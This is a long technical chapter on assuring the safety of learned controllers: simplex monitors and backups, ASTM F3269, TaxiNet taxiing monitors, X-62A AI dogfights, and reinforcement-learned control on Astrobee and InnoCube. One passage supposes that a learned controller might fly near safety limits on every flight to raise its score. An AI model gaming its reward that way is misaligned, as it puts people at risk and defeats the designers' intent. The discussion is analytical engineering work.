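The third premise fails if the backup performs worse than expected. Suppose the aircraft in the example can accelerate upwards at only 30 metres per second squared, perhaps because it carries heavy weapons. If the monitor is still set for 40 and triggers the backup only at 175 metres, the aircraft will hit the ground at 50 metres per second. Tests of the main controller will not reveal this, because the backup rarely acts in normal flight. Engineers have to test the backup on purpose, across the whole range of speeds, weights and attitudes in which it might take over.

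Even a well-tested backup may protect against only one danger. A pull-up that avoids the ground could lead into another aircraft. A combined system can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it is expensive to develop. Separate monitors for each danger are easier to verify, but the aircraft needs a way to decide which one takes priority. One design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may have to leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

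Finally, some vehicles may have no state to which a backup could safely return them, such as a rocket that is about to land.

### How ASTM F3269 divides the burden of proof

ASTM International's standard F3269 applies the simplex architecture to uncrewed aircraft. It was the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance, which uses monitors and backups to keep a system safe during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it places the heaviest verification burden on the monitor, the backup controller and the logic that switches between controllers. This lets developers use a main controller that they cannot verify to current certification standards. The architecture also allows for several backups, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding traffic. A second version of the standard allows for filters.

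This moves the assurance work to components that suit conventional methods. For example, developers can trace the requirement "roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g" to code and test it under DO-178C.

Some designers do not trust the backup either, so they have the monitor check that each escape path the backup generates is safe and ends in a safe region. If the backup fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check. The backup could then be a neural network too, but safety still depends on the monitor's simulation and on the vehicle's ability to follow the stored path.

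Dividing the work this way greatly reduces the amount of testing, but a lot remains. Suppose a learned controller would crash once in 1,000 flight hours without protection. A monitor and backup that prevent 98 per cent of those crashes reduce the rate to one in 50,000 hours. To reach one in a billion, they could fail no more than once in a million emergencies. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about three million successful recoveries. That is a thousandth of the three billion hours needed to test the whole aircraft, but about 1,800 times as many recoveries as the Air Force flew.

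The other way to reach the target is to improve the main controller. With the same 98 per cent protection, it would have to cause an emergency no more than once in 20 million hours. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. Experience with pilots may be a poor guide to how often a learned controller will need rescuing. Pilots try to avoid the ground, whereas a learned controller might fly close to the boundary on every flight if that improves its score.

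Regulators have not decided how much credit to give this arrangement. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assessed run-time assurance as a way to reduce the risks of machine learning in aircraft and recommended more research on real-time monitoring.

### Simplex designs for neural controllers

A neural network can endanger its own monitor if both run on the same computer. The network may use up the processor's time, or an attacker may break in through the large software libraries it needs. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) separate the network from the monitor with a hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and the other runs the sensors, motors,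 monitor and backup under an operating system with predictable timing.

If the network gives a dangerous command or misses its deadline, the backup takes over. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a rotating pendulum, which the controller must keep balanced upright, and on a small rover. For the pendulum, they computed an ellipse-shaped recoverable set from a Lyapunov function. They could not write equations for everything the rover might meet, so its monitor uses simpler limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles, which give a weaker guarantee of safety.

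Nesti and colleagues also point out that switching between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, and that communication between the virtual machines adds delay. Engineers have to measure that delay and include it in the second premise.

Jäger and colleagues worked on making the recoverable set less conservative for a wheeled robot that follows a path. Before the robot runs, they divide the possible conditions, such as how sharply the path bends, into small ranges and compute a recoverable set for each. While the robot drives, the monitor combines the sets that apply to the current conditions, so it doesn't have to treat a straight path as if it had the sharpest possible bend. It can also choose whichever of several backup controllers will recover fastest.

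The monitor protected a network that had learned by imitation, and it kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. A check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The safety argument has to use the worst-case time, but an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second would lose only about 40 centimetres of altitude in that time.

Engineers can also train a network to represent the barrier function, but then they must prove this second network correct. Checking it over all possible states quickly becomes impractical. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check it during operation, and only for the states the vehicle could reach in the next few moments.

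This check has to finish early enough for the backup to act. Suppose the backup needs three seconds to make the vehicle safe and the monitor observes the vehicle every 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the warning always comes in time if each check covers the next 3.2 seconds and takes less than 0.1 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds cover the time from the start of one check to the end of the next. They applied the method to a satellite approaching another spacecraft. The method can still raise false alarms, because it considers every state the satellite might reach and not only those it will reach.

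Researchers have begun to consider the same arrangement for systems that use much larger models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using language and vision models to help a vehicle interpret its surroundings and plan, but not to control it directly. A smaller learned controller would control the vehicle, with a monitor and a verified backup. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the design.

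Unlike the backup controller of the rover or the wheeled robot, an aeroplane's has to keep the vehicle moving. This makes the recoverable set harder to compute and mistakes in it more dangerous.

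## Monitors for an aircraft that taxis by camera

An aircraft on the ground can stop, so its backup controller may need to do little more than brake. But steering by camera makes the monitor much harder to design. Auto GCAS gets the F-16's height and speed from navigation equipment. If a neural network instead estimates an aircraft's position from camera images, a monitor that relies on that estimate cannot detect its errors. Researchers have studied this problem on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway.

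### From an image to a steering command

TaxiNet uses a camera on the aircraft's right wing. From each image it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, called the cross-track error, and the angle between its heading and the centreline, called the heading error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examined a version with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Each image contains 216,000 numbers, whereas an ACAS Xu network has five inputs.

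A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (whose first author is not the Katz of *Reluplex*), give a simple rule for a smaller network that does the same task:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where φ is the steering angle in degrees, p the cross-track error in metres and θ the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 2 metres to the right of the centreline and points 5 degrees further right, the controller steers 3.7 degrees to the left. Engineers can easily verify this rule, but it is only as good as the estimates of p and θ.

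Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). When the researchers started the aircraft up to 8 metres away, they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres. Păsăreanu and colleagues used wider limits, which mark actual danger. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, so that it does not leave the taxiway, and within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

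TaxiNet's average error on 11,108 images from Boeing was 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. The distance error is most of the 1.5 metres allowed, but the controller receives a new image many times a second, and random errors largely cancel out. Errors that persist from one image to the next are more dangerous. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes simulated runs in which the network mistook other runway markings for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports failures near the runway's edges and traces some to the position of the camera. The camera is on the right wing, so the view from the left of the centreline is not a mirror image of the view from the right.

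### Why the monitor needs other information

Suppose the aircraft is 7 metres from the centreline, but TaxiNet estimates 1 metre. A monitor that checks this estimate against an 8-metre limit will detect no problem. The simplex argument therefore works only if engineers can limit the error in the monitor's own position estimate.

Another sensor that can supply that estimate may still be unsuitable for steering, which needs a much more accurate position than a monitor does. An error of 2 metres is too large for following the centreline to within 1.5 metres, but it may be small enough to show that an aircraft is approaching the edge of a runway 20 metres wide. The other sensor may also work only some of the time.

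### Four monitors and three commands

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) demonstrated an arrangement of several monitors. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes it in detail. It follows ASTM F3269, with these monitors:

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity measurements to estimate cross-track error | Whenever it is available and more accurate than computer vision |
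| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate | When neither of the others is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To decide whether normal taxiing can resume |

The order reflects how quickly errors grow. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the estimated position will be wrong by 3 metres after a minute. The computer-vision monitor can correct this drift by resetting the position. If the inertial sensor's acceleration is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error is only half a metre after 10 seconds but 18 metres after a minute, so the inertial monitor can cover only a short gap.

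A component called the monitor selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager uses this estimate and the aircraft's braking performance to predict where the aircraft would stop. It then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, depending on the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping point.

Slowing down leaves more room for error. Suppose an aircraft points 10 degrees away from the centreline and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From 5 metres per second, it stops in 12.5 metres and moves 2.2 metres sideways. From half that speed, it moves about 0.5 metres sideways. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and may reduce the monitors' uncertainty, so the aircraft may not have to stop at all.

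Cofer's team generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with a proof that each meets its specification. They also checked that the components' assumptions and guarantees fit together. These proofs cover the logic but not the sensors. Glare or a dirty lens could affect both TaxiNet and the computer-vision monitor, because both need to see the centreline. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

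### Demonstrations and aircraft tests

Collins Aerospace led the project and ran the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Cofer's team trained networks badly to produce unsafe behaviour. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation shows individual runs but no rates for missed dangers or unnecessary stops. The tests also favour a monitor that uses GPS, because a change in light affects the camera but not GPS.

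Boeing later tested automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California. According to Boeing (2025), the pilots on board kept their hands largely off the controls while engineers in a trailer sent digital taxi instructions. The account gives no error rates. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the system used machine learning and that the tests were part of a project with EASA.

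Airbus has tested for longer. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reports 500 hours of AI-assisted ground operations over three years. Even if nothing had gone wrong in those 500 hours, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that failures occur less often than about once every 170 hours.

### How well monitors detect wrong estimates

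With an independent sensor, the rates of missed dangers and false alarms depend on the sensor's accuracy and the alarm threshold. Suppose the limit is 8 metres, the alarm sounds at 6, and the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The monitor will miss an aircraft at 8 metres in 2.3 per cent of measurements and raise a false alarm equally often for one at 4 metres. With a standard deviation of half a metre, both rates fall to about 3 in 100,000. Real sensors can also fail in ways that a normal distribution does not describe.

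A consistency check over time needs no second position sensor. An aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and points 10 degrees off the centreline moves sideways by less than 9 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If TaxiNet's estimate jumps by 3 metres in that time, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. But if the network keeps mistaking an edge line for the centreline, its estimates will be consistent but wrong, and the check will miss the error. The inertial monitor is a stronger check because it measures the motion separately, but it also must start from a correct position. Cofer's work does not report a miss rate for either kind of check.

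Researchers have measured more about detectors that examine the image or the network's response to it. A common one is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) used an autoencoder to trigger braking in simulated taxiing with increasingly corrupted images. Over 80 per cent of the runs the detector stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. This figure does not give the chance that it would stop a safe run.

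Păsăreanu and colleagues instead looked for patterns inside TaxiNet that tend to accompany large errors. They recorded the outputs of units in its last three hidden layers on 5,554 images and extracted rules, each a list of conditions on particular units. One rule with eight conditions matched 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on all of them. They then used such rules to reject some of the other 11,108 images.

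Their published counts allow us to calculate error rates for the heading, which they sorted into straight, left and right:

| TaxiNet's heading category | Images | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3,333 | 1,143 | 2,190 |
| Correct | 7,775 | 840 | 6,935 |

The check missed 66 per cent of the wrong headings and rejected 11 per cent of the correct ones. It was designed to find errors of a certain size rather than wrong categories, so these rates may understate how well it does its intended job. It is still far too weak to be the only monitor.

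Whether an image is familiar also does not fully determine whether the aircraft is safe. A 3-metre error may be harmless in the middle of a runway but disastrous at the edge. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* found that neither the size of the network's error nor disagreement among several similar networks reliably predicted whether the aircraft would leave the runway. The researchers therefore trained a detector on images labelled by what happened to the aircraft afterwards. When the detector raised an alarm, the aircraft slowed down.

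*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested this approach with two backups, slowing down and switching to GPS. Both made failures less common in simulation. The detector reduced the system's processing rate from 33 images a second to 25, so at 5 metres per second the aircraft travelled 20 centimetres between images instead of 15.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the network return a set of possible positions and headings instead of a single estimate. The researchers use test images to make the sets large enough to contain the true state a chosen share of the time, such as 99 per cent. A filter called a shield then permits only commands that are safe for every state in the set. But at 25 images a second, a 1 per cent miss rate means the set leaves out the true state once every four seconds on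 average. Sizing the sets this way also assumes that images in service resemble the test images.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

To prove anything about the whole system, engineers need a model of what the camera will see. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid modelling images by replacing the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. For example, TaxiNet classed 2,139 of 7,035 images with a straight heading as pointing left, so the table gives this mistake a probability of 30.4 per cent.

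A program called PRISM uses this table, along with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, to calculate the probability that the aircraft will break one of the limits within a given number of decisions.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight. With the published probabilities, it wrongly turns right 27 per cent of the time. It is then to the right of the centreline and pointing right, and the chance that it turns right again is 3.7 per cent. In this model, a second right turn breaks the 35-degree limit, so the probability of failing this way is about 1 per cent. If the system rejects suspicious images and takes new ones, the probability falls to about 0.4 per cent, even though this check misses most wrong headings.

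The model treats each mistake as independent of the one before. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one mistake may cause the next. If this made a second wrong turn ten times as likely, the probability of failure would rise to about 10 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much depends on those conditions. They divided the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet put the heading in the right category for 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline in 40 time steps, if it started straight and centred with a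 probability of at least 90 per cent:

| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for bright conditions and much too low for dark ones. Restricting TaxiNet to bright conditions would help a great deal, but even the 3 per cent figure for those conditions is far too high without a monitor.

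Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of light and dark stretches. If each stretch has a failure probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a state from which the same bound applies, the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 1 per cent, the bound reaches 39 per cent after 50 stretches.

Someone still has to list the conditions in advance and collect images of each. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a later step that tests whether a guarantee based on one set of data still holds where the system will operate.

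### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every image in some range, not a probability. They used a control network with greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels and proceeded as follows:

1. They produced 10,000 images in a flight simulator, at various offsets and headings along 200 metres of one runway.
2. They trained a second network, the generator, to produce similar images. Its inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading, and two extra numbers that account for differences such as the position of the centreline's dashes.
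3. They connected the generator to the control network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so existing verifiers can handle it.
4. They divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering commands in each.
5. They calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

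The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, within 10 degrees of the right heading, will reach a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stay there. At larger angles near the edge, the result was inconclusive, probably because the aircraft had no time to turn back.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image. The generator they chose closely matched most of them, while another missed large parts of the centreline. But a network may respond differently to two images that are similar but not identical. The training images also came from one stretch of simulated runway, so the proof does not cover rain, darkness or a different airport.

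Dividing the states into cells makes the proof more cautious than necessary, because every step rounds the reachable states outwards to whole cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this effect by analysing several steps together before rounding. In a taxiing test with larger cells, analysing two steps together proved that the aircraft was safe at 3 seconds, while the original method and a one-step version could not prove this.

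Better calculations do not improve the model of the camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method can mathematically describe the range of images a system may encounter. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, therefore considers perception the hardest use of neural networks to verify. Cofer thinks small networks with a few well-defined inputs could qualify even at Level A, but excludes networks that work from images.

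*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the safety requirement and derives a precise condition that TaxiNet's estimates must satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe. Engineers still have to test whether the network meets that condition on real images.

### Why it helps that the aircraft can stop

An aircraft that has stopped on the runway will stay there, so *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* defines its safe end states as those in which the aircraft is stationary and within 6 metres of the centreline. The aircraft can also brake without a camera. The monitor only has to act while there is still enough room to stop, which was 12.5 metres in the earlier braking example.

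Stopping is also risky, because a stationary aircraft may block a runway that another aircraft needs for landing. Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops as a requirement, along with staying on the runway. False alarms must therefore be rare. At 25 images a second, a detector that is wrong about one image in 1,000 would raise a false alarm every 40 seconds.

The system can wait for several alarms in a row before stopping. Păsăreanu and colleagues' model aborts only after rejecting ten consecutive images. In the model, 18 per cent of images fail the check, so if rejections were independent, it would abort about three times in 100 million decisions. Fog or a dirty lens could spoil all ten images, but then the aircraft should stop.

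At 25 images a second, ten images take 0.4 seconds. In that time, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second travels 2 metres, and if it points 10 degrees off the centreline, it moves about 35 centimetres sideways. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second would travel 28 metres. It also cannot stop in the air, so its backup would have to make it climb away and fly another approach.

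## Reinforcement-learned controllers on a fighter aircraft and in orbit

The US Air Force has let learned controllers fly a fighter in a dogfight, where it cannot brake to a stop as a taxiing aircraft can. The fighter is the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California can program to handle like other aircraft. In 2025, other teams used reinforcement learning to control a robot inside the International Space Station and to turn a small satellite.

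### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The fighter's controllers, which the Air Force calls agents, came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. In August 2020, agents from several teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the agent that came second. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train several controllers, each for a different part of a fight, and the agent switched between them during the fight. It beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five times out of five.

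The winning agent also beat a human pilot in all five simulated fights. But according to The Washington Times (2024), its training had not yet covered the rules that keep pilots safe. Rewarding an agent only for winning does not train it to follow such rules.

Agents first flew the real aircraft in December 2022. AFRL reports 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and a programme of its own. The opponents were simulated, and the agents kept the aircraft inside its permitted airspace. Four teams supplied agents for ACE, and engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the flights had no major problems but that the results differed somewhat from the simulations.

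ACE made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have collided in just over a second on a direct course.

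### More than 200 limits and a safety pilot

A system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s protects the X-62A. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the agent at any time.

This is a simplex architecture with a human as the final backup. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots". But because of the safety trips, the Air Force rated every test low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

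The safety trips also let the team change the software so quickly, because retraining the main controller of a simplex architecture does not invalidate the safety argument. An official quoted by AFRL said the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. Some updates reached the aircraft in flight, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

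### What the dogfights showed about safety

Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Defense News that the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents". The flights are good evidence for that claim, but much weaker evidence that the agents would be safe without the protection around them.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights. We cannot infer from this how often the automatic trips disconnected one. A pilot may have had no need to act because a trip had already acted.

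The record is hard to interpret because software changes averaged almost 5,000 lines per flight, so the 21 flights did not all test the same controller. An agent that flew well in September 2023 may have had little in common with one that flew well the previous December. Even if a single unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights successfully, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight, with 95 per cent confidence.

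The Air Force and DARPA refused to say how many of the dogfights the agents won, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agents performed. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists other gaps. The aircraft did not use real sensors to find its opponent, and it had not faced an uncooperative adversary or a contested environment. Every team had to train its agent for the same task by the same method.

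### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

ACE's combat demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*, and other programmes have since used the X-62A. In a missile-evasion project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin trained an agent within hours on billions of simulated missions. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the project also tested algorithms that measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Engineers could use this measurement to detect when an agent has met conditions its training did not prepare it for.

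In April 2026 the X-62A flew with a real sensor, an infrared pod that detects other aircraft by their heat. Agents used the pod's data to steer the X-62A towards airborne targets and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 jet trainer (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Parallel tests included software rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits its users have set (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The next upgrade will add a radar and more computing power.

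The Air Force has also begun to use ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A kit installed on the aircraft connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the core software, and the pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test teams of agents in longer-range combat, but says that "many hard questions remain" about how well they perform and whether they can be trusted.

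By October 2026 the Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for X-62A tests in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). The organisers planned to choose only three research scenarios. Almost four years after the first flights, safety pilots are still on board.

### An F-15 whose network learned in flight

NASA had put a neural network into a fighter's flight controls much earlier, although a human still flew the aircraft. Its Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help a pilot keep control of a damaged F-15. The network kept learning in the air, so the FAA would call it a "learning" system. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 NASA first let it learn during simulated failures.

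The network corrected a conventional controller instead of replacing it. When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond. The conventional controller then used its own model of the aircraft to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If the real response differed from the reference, the network adjusted its weights to reduce the difference.

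Suppose moving the tail surfaces by 1 degree normally produces a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared, and damage halves this. The pilot asks for 20. The conventional controller moves the surfaces by 2 degrees, which produces only 10. The network detects the shortfall and increases the command until the surfaces move by 4 degrees.

To limit the risk, NASA flew the aircraft below the speed of sound and chose only failures that would not overload the structure or make the aircraft too hard to handle. Engineers tried each failure in a piloted simulator first. In flight, software imitated the failure by holding a control surface still or altering its commands. Safety monitoring could disengage the network, but Bosworth, a NASA engineer, reports that this happened only when the pilot made very aggressive movements.

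Two kinds of simulated failure gave different results. In one, software made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The network restored some of the lost stability, but the failure was milder than planned because the real F-15 was more stable than NASA's model of it.

In the other, software froze one stabilator, which is half of the horizontal tail. The two halves normally move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to roll it. With one frozen, a pitch command also rolls the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that pilots flew in formation with this failure, with and without the network's help.

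The network helped little here and introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections come at the wrong moment and make the motion worse. Bosworth points to an interaction between the pilot and the network, as both were adapting to the failure. For example, if the controls are only half as effective, the pilot may learn to move the stick twice as far. If the network meanwhile doubles the command, the aircraft responds twice as strongly as the pilot intended, and the pilot then overcorrects. NASA later redesigned the controller and got better results in flight.

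The network learned much as NASA had predicted. Its weights moved in the right direction, and turbulence and sensor noise did not disrupt them. The trouble came from combining the network with the pilot, so it would have been hard to find by examining the network alone.

### A robot inside the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres across, that floats inside the space station and moves using electric fans. On 27 May 2025, a team at the US Naval Research Laboratory controlled it with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer…*, believe this was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space.

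The network took the robot's distance from its goal, orientation error and velocities as inputs, and output the force and torque to apply. Astrobee's existing software still estimated the robot's position and calculated how to use the fans.

In training, the network received points for moving the robot closer to the goal and lost points for moving it fast. It trained on many simulated robots in parallel, with different goals and, in some experiments, different masses. Engineers call this variation domain randomisation. The network has to find commands that work across the whole range, so it should also cope with a real robot that falls within that range.

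Chapin and colleagues then tested the network in NASA's simulator and on a real Astrobee floating on a cushion of air above a granite table. The table lets the robot slide and turn but not rise or tip over. They used the results to revise the training before the flight.

The researchers had about seven minutes of testing time on the station, enough for eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and then tried to dock. During the first attempt, its position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software automatically switched to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked while its communication link was down.

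Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure, but they suspect that the robot misjudged its position. If so, the backup may have been using the same faulty estimate. Holding still was safe anyway because Astrobee moves slowly inside a room and would not fall.

The learned controller was less accurate than the standard one but stayed within the tolerances that Astrobee uses to define a successful move. In simulation, it overshot slightly when undocking and drifted sideways and turned more than the standard controller did. For the real undocking, Chapin and colleagues compared it with an idealised simulation of the standard controller, so part of the difference may come from the simulation rather than the controllers.

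### Turning a satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite that German universities launched in January 2025. When a motor spins one of its three reaction wheels one way, the satellite turns the other way. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn InnoCube to a chosen attitude and hold it there.

The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and sets the torque of each wheel once a second. Its 39 inputs include the satellite's attitude error and rotation now and a second earlier, so its commands can reflect how the satellite is responding. Each calculation takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's small processor.

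The final stage of training lasted a billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of control at one command per second. The simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning about each axis by up to 15 per cent and added sensor errors slightly larger than those the team had measured in a vacuum chamber. The reward was highest when the satellite pointed within about 1 degree of its target, and fell when the satellite turned too fast or the commands changed abruptly.

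The real wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not model. Each could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after power-up. They also sometimes failed to respond at low speeds, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute (rpm). Djebko and colleagues deliberately did not retrain the network to account for these behaviors.

The first turn in orbit took place on 30 October 2025, with an earlier version of the network. In December the team tested the final version and InnoCube's standard controller on two sets of turns. They counted a turn as successful if the error about every axis fell below 1 degree and stayed there for at least 15 seconds:

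| Test | Learned controller in orbit | Time to settle in orbit | Time to settle in simulation | Standard controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 7 of 7 succeeded | 44–96 s | 14–38 s | 3 of 7 succeeded |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6 succeeded | 52–124 s | 26–96 s | 2 of 6 succeeded |

The learned controller was as accurate in orbit as in simulation, but on average it took almost twice as long to settle. The standard controller moved the satellite more smoothly, and it would have passed every test if the limit had been 2 degrees instead of 1. Its designers had not tried to make it accurate, because InnoCube's most demanding original task allowed an error of 17 degrees. The comparison therefore does not show that a learned controller is better than a well-tuned conventional one.

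All the errors are relative to the attitude InnoCube calculated from its gyroscopes, and the satellite has no star tracker to check this calculation. If the gyroscopes drifted, the satellite would slowly turn away from its target without affecting the published figures.

A separate program called the Safety Cage protected the satellite. It limited the speed and torque of the wheels, and would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second. These limits hold whatever the network commands. Starting from rest, the satellite can reach only about 12 degrees per second around either short axis with the wheel at its limit of 1,500 rpm. The satellite is easier to turn around its long axis, where a wheel limited to 700 rpm could still turn it at about 24 degrees per second, so the separate limit on rotation is necessary there.

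The backup was to let InnoCube drift until an operator restarted it. This was safe because the satellite has solar panels on all its long sides and generates enough power even when it tumbles. Djebko and colleagues limited each experiment to 15 minutes. The Safety Cage never intervened, partly because they had retrained the network to stay within the cage's limits. The earlier version had learned without any limit on rotation and might have triggered a shutdown during a large turn.

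### Transfer, performance and rare failures

A few flights can show whether a controller trained in simulation also works on the real vehicle. If the simulator is badly wrong about something that always matters, such as the vehicle's mass, the error is likely to show on the first flight. InnoCube's controller succeeded in all 13 turns even though its simulator had modelled the wheels poorly, which is strong evidence that the controller transfers from simulation to orbit for turns of that kind. These turns provide little evidence about conditions that InnoCube did not encounter, such as a complete wheel failure.

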